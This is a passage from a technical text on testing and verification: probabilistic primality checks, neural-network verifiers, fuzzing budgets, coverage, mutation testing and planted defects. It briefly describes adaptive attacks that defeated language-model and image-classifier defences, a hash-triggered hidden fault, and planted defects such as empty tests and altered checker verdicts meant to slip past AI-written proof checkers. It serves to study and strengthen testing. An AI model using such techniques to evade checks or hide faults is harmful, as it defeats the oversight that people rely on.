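Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that, for every odd composite number, at least three quarters of the bases are witnesses. If the program picks k bases independently at random, the chance that all of them miss is therefore at most 4^−k. For k = 20, this is less than one in a trillion. The bound holds even if an adversary chose the number, as long as they could not predict the bases. An adversary who knows the bases in advance may be able to construct a composite number that passes for all of them.

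One in a trillion is the chance that a composite number passes, not the chance that a number that has passed is composite. About one in 355 odd numbers of 1,024 bits is prime. If a random odd number of that size passes with 20 bases, the formula for belief after a clean run gives a chance of no more than 3 in 10 billion that it is composite. That is about 350 times larger than one in a trillion but still negligible.

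The difference matters more with fewer bases. With five, a composite number has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing, but the formula guarantees only that a random number that passes has at most a 26% chance of being composite. The actual chance is much lower, because most large composites have far more witnesses than the theorem requires.

The test can be made complete for numbers below 2^64. Mathematicians have shown that no composite in this range passes the test with every one of the first 12 primes as a base, so a program that tries all 12 always gets the right answer.

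Rabin's theorem follows from the arithmetic of remainders, which prevents a composite number from having only a few witnesses. Ordinary code has no such constraint, so a fault can affect only one input, as with the multiplier defect that affects one pair out of 2^54. Anyone who relies on every fault affecting at least one input in a thousand should state that as an assumption.

With a similar theorem, a tester can sometimes check a program's individual outputs. To check that a matrix C is the product of A and B, a tester can pick a random column v of zeros and ones and compare A(Bv) with Cv. This takes much less work than multiplying the matrices again. If C is wrong, the two results differ with probability at least one half, so 20 random columns miss the error less than one time in a million. The check confirms a single product but does not show that the program will compute the next one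 correctly.

### Bounding a neural network's outputs

A neural network usually has too many inputs to try them all, but a verifier can calculate limits on its output for a whole range of inputs at once. Many networks use the function ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. For example, a tiny network might compute y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and the property to check might be that y is at most 1.5.

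The simplest form of *bound propagation* passes ranges rather than single numbers through the network. If x lies in [−1, 1], then each ReLU lies in [0, 1] and their sum lies in [0, 2]. The result is inconclusive because this range includes values above 1.5. The calculation ignores that the two ReLUs cannot both be positive.

The verifier can then split the inputs into parts and bound the output on each part separately, a method called *branch and bound*. For x from −1 to 0, the first ReLU is zero and the second lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1]. For x from 0 to 1, the second ReLU is zero and the first lies in [0, 1], so y again lies in [0, 1]. The two halves cover every permitted x, so this proves the property. If the property had been that y is at most 0.9, these bounds would not have proved or disproved it, but the verifier could have found a violation by trying x = 1.

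Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Leading verifiers use straight lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two bounds, x cancels and the result is y ≤ 1, which proves the property without a split.

In larger networks even these bounds are often too loose. The verifier may then have to split on each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative. With m such ReLUs there are up to 2^m combinations, so the verifier can easily run out of time.

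### The scale that verifiers reach

The neural-network competition VNN-COMP gives an idea of what verifiers can handle. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. From the results that Kaulen and colleagues report, it settled 2,575 of the 2,699 tasks in the main track, proving 1,493 properties and finding violations of 1,082. Its results varied widely across the sets of tasks, some of which came from a second track:

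| Networks | Parameters in each | Tasks settled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The overall success rate of 95% is largely due to the sentence classifiers, which made up 40% of the main track. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 tasks allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers contain functions that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the people who proposed those tasks had removed the images that a simple method could verify.

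Verifiers have become much better at checking properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked these properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes each.

Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition had 3,618 tasks and 553 networks, the largest of which was still VGG-16. α,β-CROWN won again and settled 160 of the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks, though this result is only roughly comparable with 2025 because the images were chosen at random. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and matched α,β-CROWN on several sets of tasks.

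Computing time is still a serious limit, even for networks trained to be provably robust. In 2026, the proposer of a new set of tasks ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It timed out on 2,994 of them (5%), which took about 35 days of machine time. For the worst network, the verifier proved that 60.3% of the test images would keep their correct label under small changes and timed out on 14.3%, so the true share could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%.

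### What the proofs leave out

A proof covers only the inputs in its stated range. In the CIFAR-100 set, each task concerns one image and small changes to its pixels, so 200 proofs would cover 200 images and their close variants. For the sentence classifiers, the researchers generated rewordings of each sentence, turned each rewording into a list of 30 numbers, and sought a proof over the smallest box containing all of these lists. A rewording they did not generate may fall outside the box.

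The network in the proof may also differ from the one in use. To make the tasks manageable, their proposers gave the vision transformers fewer layers and replaced the main part of an object detector with a much smaller network. For another set of tasks, they replaced a tree of networks for looking up database records with a single network. A proof about the simplified version does not apply to the original. Even with the right network, the proof often assumes exact arithmetic and always assumes that the verifier has no bugs.

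Size is one obstacle to verifying the largest language models, which have thousands of times as many parameters as VGG-16. Another is that a verifier can only check a property written as a condition on a network's numerical inputs and outputs, and nobody knows how to write a property such as "never gives dangerous medical advice" that way.

### Choosing between proof and search

Even when a proof looks possible, it usually makes sense to start with a quick search, because one confirmed violation makes the proof unnecessary. For example, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 VNN-COMP, repeatedly adjusts an input to bring the output closer to a violation. If this fails, it tries to prove the property from bounds without splitting. On the CIFAR-100 tasks, it found 33 violations, as many as α,β-CROWN, but it proved none of the properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

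The ACAS Xu tasks allow a more exact comparison because other tools settled all of them. SuperSimple found 38 of the 47 violations, a detection probability of about 0.81. It reported no violation in the other 148 tasks, but nine of those (6%) had one. That may be good enough for deciding which version of a network to develop further, but not for an aircraft or for any system whose attackers would look for the missed violations.

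A proof is worth the extra work when a missed violation would be serious and the tester can write the property as a formula over a range of inputs that matters in practice. The system also has to stay unchanged long enough for the proof to be useful, since a proof about one version may not hold for the next. If the system changes every week, or if deciding what counts as a violation takes human judgement, the tester will mostly have to rely on search.

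Testers should also check whether a tool has proved the property or only failed to find a violation. SobolBox, another entry in VNN-COMP, samples a network's outputs and can report that a property holds without proving it. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025 it received credit for 795 such answers on the 1,080 sentence-classifier tasks. α,β-CROWN proved the property in only 433 of those tasks and reported a violation in the other 647, so at least 362 of SobolBox's answers conflict with a reported violation. Most of these violations were so slight that they counted only under the organisers' looser scoring rule, and sampling is especially likely to miss such slight violations.

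Proof can also narrow a search. If a verifier proves a property for most of the input range, the tester can devote the whole search to the rest. In a large application, the tester may be able to prove that a small component, such as the code that blocks payments above a limit, works for every input. The tester can then concentrate on searching for payments that bypass that component.

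## How a limited budget gives false reassurance

A tester who can neither prove the property nor try every input has to decide how to use a *search budget*, the trials, time, computing power or staff hours available for finding a violation. Even a very large budget can leave the detection probability close to zero.

### How many trials a rare fault takes

If each trial has an independent chance p of hitting a violation, one trial misses with probability 1 − p, and all n trials miss with probability

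(1 − p)^n

Suppose a function crashes on exactly one 32-bit number. A random trial hits that number with probability 2^−32, or about one in 4.3 billion. A billion random trials still have a 79% chance of missing it. If the tester initially thought there was a 50% chance of such a fault, a billion trials without a crash lower that probability only to 44%.

| Chance of a hit per trial | All miss in 1,000 trials | All miss in 1 million | All miss in 1 billion |
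|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 4.3 billion (one 32-bit value) | over 99.99% | 99.98% | 79% |

For small p, the miss probability is close to e^(−np), so it depends only on np, the expected number of hits. It is about 37% after 1/p trials and 5% after 3/p. A 95% chance of finding the bad 32-bit number takes about 13 billion random trials. Trying every number in order is certain to find it within 4.3 billion, because no trial repeats a number.

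The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot about 100 subjects and words each question in 1,000 ways. If the fault depends only on the subject and affects one subject in 1,000, the 100,000 questions amount to 100 trials, and the tester will miss the fault 90% of the time.

Some faults are practically impossible to find by testing, whatever the budget. The function SHA-256 turns any input into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the number to the input. Suppose a program fails only when the SHA-256 value of its input equals a number stored in the code. If a billion computers had each tried a trillion inputs a second since the universe began, their chance of triggering the fault would be about 4 in 10^39.

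Whoever wrote that code could trigger the violation at once by choosing the input first and storing its SHA-256 hash. A reviewer can see the suspicious comparison but cannot produce the input. A run that finds no violation is therefore almost no evidence against one hidden this way.

### What each kind of search follows

Random search doesn't use the results of earlier trials. When violations are rare among the inputs it generates, it can run for a long time without finding one, even if the fault is simple.

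Coverage-guided search looks for inputs that make the program do something new. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) describes how the fuzzer AFL does this. AFL randomly changes an existing input and runs the program on the result. A branch is one of the ways a program can continue after a decision, such as an "if". If the new input makes the program take a branch that no earlier input reached, or take a known branch sufficiently more often, AFL keeps that input and changes it further.

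This can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a program checks a four-byte password one byte at a time and crashes if all four are right. Each correct byte leads to a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that input and only has to find the next byte. If each trial sets one randomly chosen byte to a random value, finding the next correct byte takes 1,024 trials on average, and finding the whole password takes about 4,100. Guessing all four bytes at random would take about 4.3 billion.

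If the program instead compares all four bytes at once, it takes the same branch for a password with three correct bytes as for one with none, so the fuzzer does no better than random search. Some fuzzers get around this by also recording the values the program compares, so a partly correct password counts as progress. That doesn't help with SHA-256, because a small change to the input changes the whole output unpredictably.

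Gradient-guided search suits neural networks, whose outputs usually change gradually with their inputs. The tool calculates how a slight change to each input number would affect the output. It then moves the input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, and repeats. One such calculation gives a useful direction even for an image with a million pixels.

The search stops making progress where the output is flat, or at a peak that is not the highest one. Suppose the property is that a network's output stays below 1. The output forms a broad hill that peaks at 0.9 over most of the input range, and a spike that reaches 1.2 over one thousandth of it. A search that starts on the hill climbs to 0.9 and stops. It finds the violation only if it starts on the spike, and 100 random starting points all miss the spike with probability 0.90.

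The number of samples needed to find a violation can also vary widely between similar systems. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) describes a falsifier that samples a network's outputs and concentrates on promising regions without calculating gradients. It was run 100 times on each of several ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks that violate the same property. On one network it found a violation every time, with 36 samples. On another it needed about 70,000 samples and still failed in four of the 100 runs. A tester who based the budget on the first network would probably have reported the second as free of violations.

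### Answering "holds" after finding nothing

SobolBox, the VNN-COMP entry that answers "holds" without a proof, combines sampling with optimisation. The 2026 version, which Ladner and colleagues describe, spreads sample inputs evenly over the permitted range, selects the regions with the highest and lowest outputs, and searches those regions for more extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it treats the most extreme outputs it has found as the limits of what the network can produce, and answers "holds" if those limits exclude a violation.

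A verifier that uses bound propagation calculates a range that may be too wide but always contains every output, whereas the range SobolBox finds may be too narrow. On the network with the spike, SobolBox could easily sample only outputs of at most 0.9 and wrongly return "holds".

In the 2025 results, the number of SobolBox's "holds" answers that were accepted depended heavily on the scoring rule. Kaulen and colleagues report that under the strict rule, the organisers accepted 1,122 of these answers and marked 55 of SobolBox's results wrong. Under the looser rule, which also counted near-violations, they accepted 740 and marked 437 results wrong. The change affected 382 answers, about a third of those accepted under the strict rule. The number of accepted proofs from α,β-CROWN stayed the same.

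Some of the 382 answers may be correct, because rounding can decide such close cases. Some accepted answers may also be wrong, because they could be overturned only if a competitor produced a counterexample.

In 2026, the organisers accepted 204 of SobolBox's "holds" answers and marked two of its results wrong. The drop in errors doesn't show that the search improved, because the set of tasks had changed and slight violations could no longer overturn a "holds" answer.

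### Reaching a line is not testing it

*Code coverage* is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. It is easy to measure, so testers often report it as evidence of thoroughness.

The list function from the first section shows what coverage can miss. It returns the element just before a given value. On the list [4, 7, 9], testing it with 9 and then with 5 runs every line and takes both branches of its only decision. Both results are correct, so the tests pass with 100% coverage. The faulty line ran, but it fails only when the value is the first element, which neither test used.

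Low coverage is much more informative than high coverage. If the tests never ran 40% of the lines, they could not have exposed a fault that shows up only when one of those lines runs.

Studies disagree about how well coverage predicts the number of faults that tests find. Coverage is hard to assess on its own partly because a larger set of tests usually has higher coverage and also finds more faults simply because it is larger. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) therefore compared sets with the same number of tests, using deliberately inserted faults to measure how effective each set was. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) reports that they found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness in this comparison.

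According to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), Kochhar and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of bugs reported after release in 100 open-source Java projects. This is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems, because widely used projects may have both better tests and more people reporting bugs. In an earlier study of two large systems, Kochhar and colleagues found a moderate correlation between coverage and test effectiveness in one system and a strong correlation in the other.

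The evidence from fuzzing is more favourable. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a study in which fuzzers found more bugs as they reached more code. This makes sense because a fuzzer may run each newly reached line millions of times with different data, while an ordinary test may run it once.

How well coverage indicates that tests will catch a bug also depends on which version of the code they were written from. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, collected more than 100,000 tests that 11 language models had written for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Some coverage measures gave a useful indication of which models' tests would catch the bug when the models were given the corrected code, but coverage was unreliable when they were given the faulty code.

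A likely reason is that a model can base a test's expected result on what the code does instead of what it should do. In Python, the faulty list function returns 9 for the element before 4, so a model might write a test that expects 9. That test would pass even though it runs the faulty line on the input that triggers the fault.

### A 16-year-old fault in a video decoder

FFmpeg, a library that many browsers, phones and streaming services use to process video, is among the most heavily tested programs in the world. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview had found a fault in FFmpeg that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a code change in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability.

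The fault is in the decoder for H.264, a common video format that divides each frame into slices. The decoder keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to, and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Real videos have only a few slices per frame. But if someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is also number 65,535, because numbering starts at 0. The decoder then treats a block outside the frame as part of that slice and writes to memory it shouldn't.

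Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's account in PiunikaWeb (2026). The line works correctly on almost any video, so running it more often on ordinary frames would not have helped. Coverage does not guide a fuzzer towards 65,536 slices either, because a frame with 500 slices may take the same branches as one with 400.

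Mythos Preview read the code, formed hypotheses about what might go wrong, and ran the program to check them. It used a sanitizer to confirm memory errors, as fuzzers commonly do, so it differed from them mainly in how it chose inputs. Carlini and colleagues think the fault would be hard to exploit for anything worse than a crash, so its survival is better evidence about the search methods than about the danger to users.

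FFmpeg's developers fixed the fault, but others remained. InfoQ's *AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video Can Provide Attackers Access* (2026) reports that researchers at the software company JFrog later disclosed another 16-year-old flaw, this time a critical one that could let an attacker run code on the victim's computer.

### Each new fault costs more than the last

Testers who find nothing often run the same search for longer or on more machines. Böhme and Falk studied what this achieves by fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs with two coverage-guided fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, using more than four years of processor time.

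Extra machines find the same faults much sooner. In a set of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, 512 machines would take less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But finding additional faults in the same time required exponentially more machines. Each new vulnerability multiplied the number needed, often by about two.

The miss formula suggests why new faults become harder to find. Suppose a program has many faults, and a random trial triggers one with probability 1 in 10, another 1 in 100, another 1 in 1,000, and so on. A thousand trials find 2.7 of these faults on average, 10,000 find 3.7 and 100,000 find 4.7. Each additional fault takes ten times as many trials because the easier ones have already been found.

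Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month and finds five critical bugs. After Google fixes them, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find five more in a month. This should reassure the defender somewhat, but only if the attacker uses the same kind of search.

The researchers estimated the results for hundreds of machines by dividing the recorded times from ordinary runs. This assumes that more machines produce inputs proportionally faster and lose no time to coordination, so a real search would take longer. The exponential pattern also depends on how common the remaining faults are, and for some programs the returns diminished even faster.

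In the set of 25 programs, LibFuzzer found one vulnerability within 20 seconds in each of 20 runs. It never found two others, in runs of up to six hours each. A tester who didn't already know about those two vulnerabilities would have seen 20 clean runs.

Searches by language models can depend just as much on chance. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, at a total cost of under $20,000. The most serious fault it found was a 27-year-old one that lets an attacker crash the machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. If one run in a thousand finds such a fault, a tester who pays for ten runs has a 99% chance of missing it.

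### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical claim from 1939, is an extreme case where a violation is easy to check but very hard to find. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map describes how it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points that are close enough together can have the same output. The conjecture was that no two points could, however far apart.

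In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) write in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the announcement credited the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. They checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle in an entry dated the same day.

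The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, yet a short calculation confirms that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explains why a brute-force search was unlikely to find it. The map consists of three polynomials with at most 120 coefficients each, which gives at most 360 numbers to adjust, but keeping the determinant of a map this size constant generally means satisfying about 1,300 equations.

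A computer could not try every possibility. The coefficients in the counterexample are whole numbers from −3 to 12, and even within that range there are 16^360 possible maps, or more than 10^433. Other counterexamples exist among them, but a random search would have almost no chance of finding one.

After the announcement, mathematicians found a more natural way to see the example. A cubic polynomial with three different linear factors can be written in three ways as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic, and the counterexample is built from this fact. A search that used this structure would have had far fewer possibilities to check. The conjecture is still open for two variables, and the lack of a counterexample there is only as informative as the methods people have used to look for one.

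### Defences that passed weak tests

A weak search is especially misleading when a system has to withstand attackers, because an attacker can study the defence and choose a better search. Researchers learned this with image classifiers in the late 2010s. Slight changes to an image, often too small to notice, can make a classifier mislabel it. Many researchers proposed defences and reported that a standard gradient-guided search rarely defeated them.

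In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine such defences from papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them interfered with the gradient, which kept the standard search from finding violations that were still there. For example, a defence might round the pixel values, which makes the output flat almost everywhere, so the search has no slope to follow. Athalye and colleagues designed searches for each defence and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

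In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve language-model defences with attacks adapted to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found almost no failures.

### Signs of a weak search

The number of trials in a report may be far larger than the number that tested anything. If a fuzzer generates a million video files and the program rejects 99% of them as malformed, only 10,000 files tested the decoder. A tester should therefore count how many inputs reached the code or behaviour in question.

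Another warning sign is that the search stopped finding anything new early on. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reports that fuzzing stops making progress after a few hours on some programs but keeps progressing for days on others. If a week of fuzzing reached its last new branch on the first afternoon and half the branches remain unreached, the other six days probably added little. But a plateau doesn't mean that nothing is left to find. Böhme and Falk saw coverage of an XML parser increase so suddenly and unexpectedly that they extended their runs to three months to investigate.

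Repeating the search with different random choices can also show that it is weak. If only one run in ten finds a particular fault, a single run had a 90% chance of missing it, and the search probably misses other faults that are similarly hard to find. Published comparisons between tools can't replace this check. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in all of them. Their own experiments showed that such problems can lead to wrong conclusions about which fuzzer is better.

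A tester can also loosen the limits until the property must fail. An image classifier cannot keep giving the right label if the search may change every pixel by any amount. If the search still finds no violation, it is broken. A gradient-guided search is also suspect if it misses violations that random changes find, since this suggests that the gradient is steering it in the wrong direction.

For a system under attack, the tester should ask whether anyone designed a search to break this particular defence. Rerunning the attacks that worked on the previous version checks whether the developers fixed those cases. But they may have blocked each of those inputs individually without fixing the underlying fault, in which case the old attacks will all fail and a slightly different one will succeed.

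## Measuring the search with planted violations

A tester can estimate the detection probability d by running the usual search on known faults, called *planted violations*. The tester puts each one in a separate copy of the system so that no fault can mask another. If the search reports 16 of 20 planted violations, the estimate of d is 0.8. Because 20 is a small sample, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.94.

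The trial has to use the same tools, time limits and oracle as the real search. Its result then reflects every kind of miss, including runs that trigger the fault but that the oracle doesn't flag. If people carry out the search, they shouldn't know what the tester planted or which copies contain a fault, because knowing would make the trial easier than the real search.

### Mutation testing

For ordinary software, a tool can do the planting by making many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a deleted statement or a < replaced by >. Each copy is called a *mutant*. The tool then runs the program's tests on every mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have *killed* the mutant. Otherwise it survives.

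The course handout *Lecture 2* uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```
function min(a, b):
    if a < b: return a
    return b
```

| Version | Change | Result of min(2, 1) | Result of min(1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 1 | 1 |
| Mutant A | a < b becomes a > b | 2 | 2 |
| Mutant B | the "if" line is gone | 1 | 2 |
| Mutant C | a < b becomes a <= b | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the only test checks that min(2, 1) is 1. It kills mutant A, but mutant B survives because it always returns the second number, which is the correct answer for this input. Mutant B's survival shows that the tests lack a case where the first number is smaller. Checking that min(1, 2) is 1 kills mutant B.

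No test can kill mutant C. It runs differently from the original only when a equals b, and then both versions return the same number. Mutant C is an *equivalent mutant*, a changed program with unchanged behaviour, so it contains no fault to find.

The *mutation score* is the share of non-equivalent mutants that the tests kill. With only the test of min(2, 1), the score is one out of two, or 50%. Counting mutant C by mistake would lower it to 33%. No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, so somebody has to examine the survivors. Any equivalent mutants left in the count make the tests look worse than they are.

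A test kills a mutant only if it runs the changed code, the change affects the result, and the test checks that result. Two tests that call min(1, 2) and min(2, 1) without checking the answers would reach 100% coverage but kill no mutants.

### Do mutants resemble real faults?

A mutation score estimates how well tests detect mutants. Using it to estimate how well they detect real faults depends on the *coupling effect*, the assumption that tests sensitive enough to catch simple faults will also catch complicated ones.

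Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined this assumption with 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they took a set of tests that missed it and added a test that exposed it. They counted the fault as coupled to mutants if the added test also killed mutants that the original tests had missed. They found that 73% of the faults were coupled to mutants.

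The mutants did not represent the other 95 faults. Just and colleagues judged that better versions of the usual changes could imitate 25 of them, such as a fault where a programmer looked for the first dot in a name instead of the last. They judged that another seven needed a new kind of change. They saw no suitable change for the remaining 63, so a perfect mutation score would give no assurance about faults like these.

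Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that the earlier study had not controlled for the number of tests, which can mislead here as it can with coverage. When they controlled for it, using real faults from nine C and Java programs, the correlation between mutation score and fault detection was weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults. But the sets of tests with the highest scores found significantly more faults than random sets of the same size.

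A later study, *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023), compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. About 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and about half of the faults had at least one such mutant.

Surviving mutants are therefore a good guide to which tests are missing, but a score of 90% does not mean the tests would catch 90% of real faults. The evidence also comes only from faults that somebody found. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 apparent bug fixes and kept the 357 that they could reproduce with a test and separate from other changes. Undiscovered faults may resemble mutants even less.

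A tester who plants faults by hand may make the opposite error and underestimate d. Andrews (2005) found that mutants were similar to real faults, while hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones.

The same thing happens when the planter can see the tests. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele (2026) showed a language model the existing tests before asking it to write mutants. On two sets of small programming problems, 87.7% and 79.1% of its mutants passed those tests but failed a larger set. Such mutants are very useful for improving the tests, but their survival rate is a poor guide to how many ordinary faults the tests would miss.

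Researchers can plant a fault in a neural network before training, for example by mislabelling some of the data, or afterwards, by altering the numbers in the trained network. Training involves chance, so a test may expose a fault in one trained copy and miss the same fault in another. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) therefore trained each version several times and calculated how often each test input exposed the fault. Faults planted before training resembled real ones more closely than those planted afterwards, but they took far longer to create because each needs a newly trained network. One study that Ahmed and colleagues cite found that altering trained networks was about 150 times faster.

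### Violations trained to escape attack

A tester can also plant violations to check a verifier, which should never report a proof of a false property. In the 2023 neural-network verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs of every property in a set of vision-transformer tasks. No other tool found a violation that contradicted these proofs, but they later turned out to be unsound.

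*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides tasks that would reveal such an error. The researchers trained 26 small networks to sort inputs, each made up of 10 to 75 random numbers, into two classes. The property to check was that the network would keep the correct label however someone changed these numbers within a fixed limit. For each network, the researchers planted a violation in each of ten tasks, 260 in total, and planted none in ten others so that toolmakers could not assume that every property was false.

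The training had two conflicting goals. At each planted point, the network had to give the wrong label, but only by a small margin, because a large one would have made the point easier to find. Everywhere else within the limits, it had to give the right label. To achieve this, the researchers repeatedly attacked the network during training and trained it to label the attack inputs correctly. Training only on the latest attack input for each task did not work, because the network became vulnerable again to earlier ones, so they kept up to 300 recent attack inputs per task. The finished networks gave the wrong label at all 260 planted points.

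They then tried to find the violations with two much stronger attacks. One was a gradient-guided search that took 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points, or five million steps per task. The other was AutoAttack, a suite that combines several kinds of attack. Together they found violations in 54 of the 260 tasks, or 21%, and found none in the other 206. The results differed greatly between networks. The attacks found nothing on ten of the networks, but found violations in all ten tasks on another.

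On two networks the researchers examined more closely, the hidden violations lay in very small regions. Changing the input numbers by less than 0.001 was enough on average to restore the right label, although the permitted changes were hundreds of times larger.

When the researchers ran several verifiers on the 206 surviving tasks, three verifiers reported proofs of false properties. On one network, nine tasks had hidden violations. α,β-CROWN reported false proofs in all nine with one setting and in six with another, and NeuralSAT did so in all nine with one setting and in three with another. The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs in 29 of 30 tasks on three other networks.

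The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both use to calculate bounds. Some of the networks contained a layer that slides a window across its input and averages the numbers inside. The library calculated bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width, so when it moved by a different amount, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Comparing the two verifiers would not have exposed this reliably, because both could give the same wrong answer. The library's developers used the test cases to fix the bug. Marabou's developers suspected that its errors came from how it works with an outside solver, but the exact cause remained unknown.

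The researchers also tested the benchmark's sensitivity by planting bugs in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One bug made the verifiers' bounds too narrow. On the four networks tested, the researchers had to shrink the bounds by 26% to 50% before a verifier reported a false proof. Another bug made the verifiers skip some cases they should have checked, and the benchmark revealed it only when the verifiers skipped at least 38% of new cases at each step. A verifier with a smaller bug could therefore pass.

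The experiment shows that a very large gradient-guided search can miss a violation that is known to exist. The attacks' 21% success rate does not estimate how often they find natural violations, because the researchers had trained the networks to resist this kind of attack, and ordinary faults are not hidden in a comparable way. Even SuperSimple found about 81% of the violations in the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where nobody had hidden them.

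### Defects planted in proof checkers

Many security analyses rely on a solver to report that no attack exists. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system that accepts such an answer only if the solver supplies a proof that a separate program, called a proof checker, confirms. AI agents wrote the checkers and proved them correct. Other tools supervised the agents' work, for example by blocking changes to the specifications.

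In November 2026, Philipp reported what happened when defects were planted throughout this system:

| Planted defect | Number planted | Number that passed at first |
|---|---|---|
| False proof given to a checker | 5 | 0 |
| Error in translating a program for the solver | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden gap in a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Empty test | 7 | 7 |
| Altered output of a checker | 3 | 3 |

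An empty test is one that cannot fail, such as a test that compares a file with itself. All seven empty tests passed because the system had no check for them. After Philipp added such a check, none passed.

The system stopped 47 of the 61 defects, or 77%, but this overall rate is misleading. It stopped all 44 false proofs and translation errors but only three of the other 17 defects. Planting more false proofs would have raised the overall rate without making the system safer. A tester should therefore report a separate detection rate for each kind of defect.

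After the repairs, the system stopped every defect in the table. As Philipp points out, this shows only that the repairs work against the defects they were written for. An early repair for altered output had already failed against two new variants from an outside reviewer. Planted defects can only represent faults that somebody thought of, but these were plausible. During development, one of the agents had written a comparison that used the wrong file names and so compared no files.

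Philipp also used mutation testing, with a program verifier in place of ordinary tests. The verifier rejected 396 of 492 mutants (80.5%). Some survivors were harmless, but six hand-written mutants that changed the checkers' printed verdicts also survived at first. One of them printed "verified" whenever the checker rejected a proof. This serious weakness would not have been apparent from the overall score. After Philipp extended the proofs to cover this part of the program, the verifier rejected all 23 mutants of this kind.

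### Bits of evidence from a clean run

The formula for belief after a clean run assumes that a system without the fault always gives a clean run. That assumption is often wrong in tests of AI models, because an acceptable model may still occasionally produce harmful output, and a skilled attacker may get some from almost any model.

In July 2026, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposed a measure that allows for this. Let q1 be the probability that a test procedure finds harm in an unsafe system, and q0 the probability that it finds harm in an acceptable one. A clean result then has probability 1 − q1 if the system is unsafe and 1 − q0 if it is acceptable. Each independent clean repetition multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). In bits, n clean repetitions carry this much evidence:

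n × |log2( (1 − q1) / (1 − q0) )|

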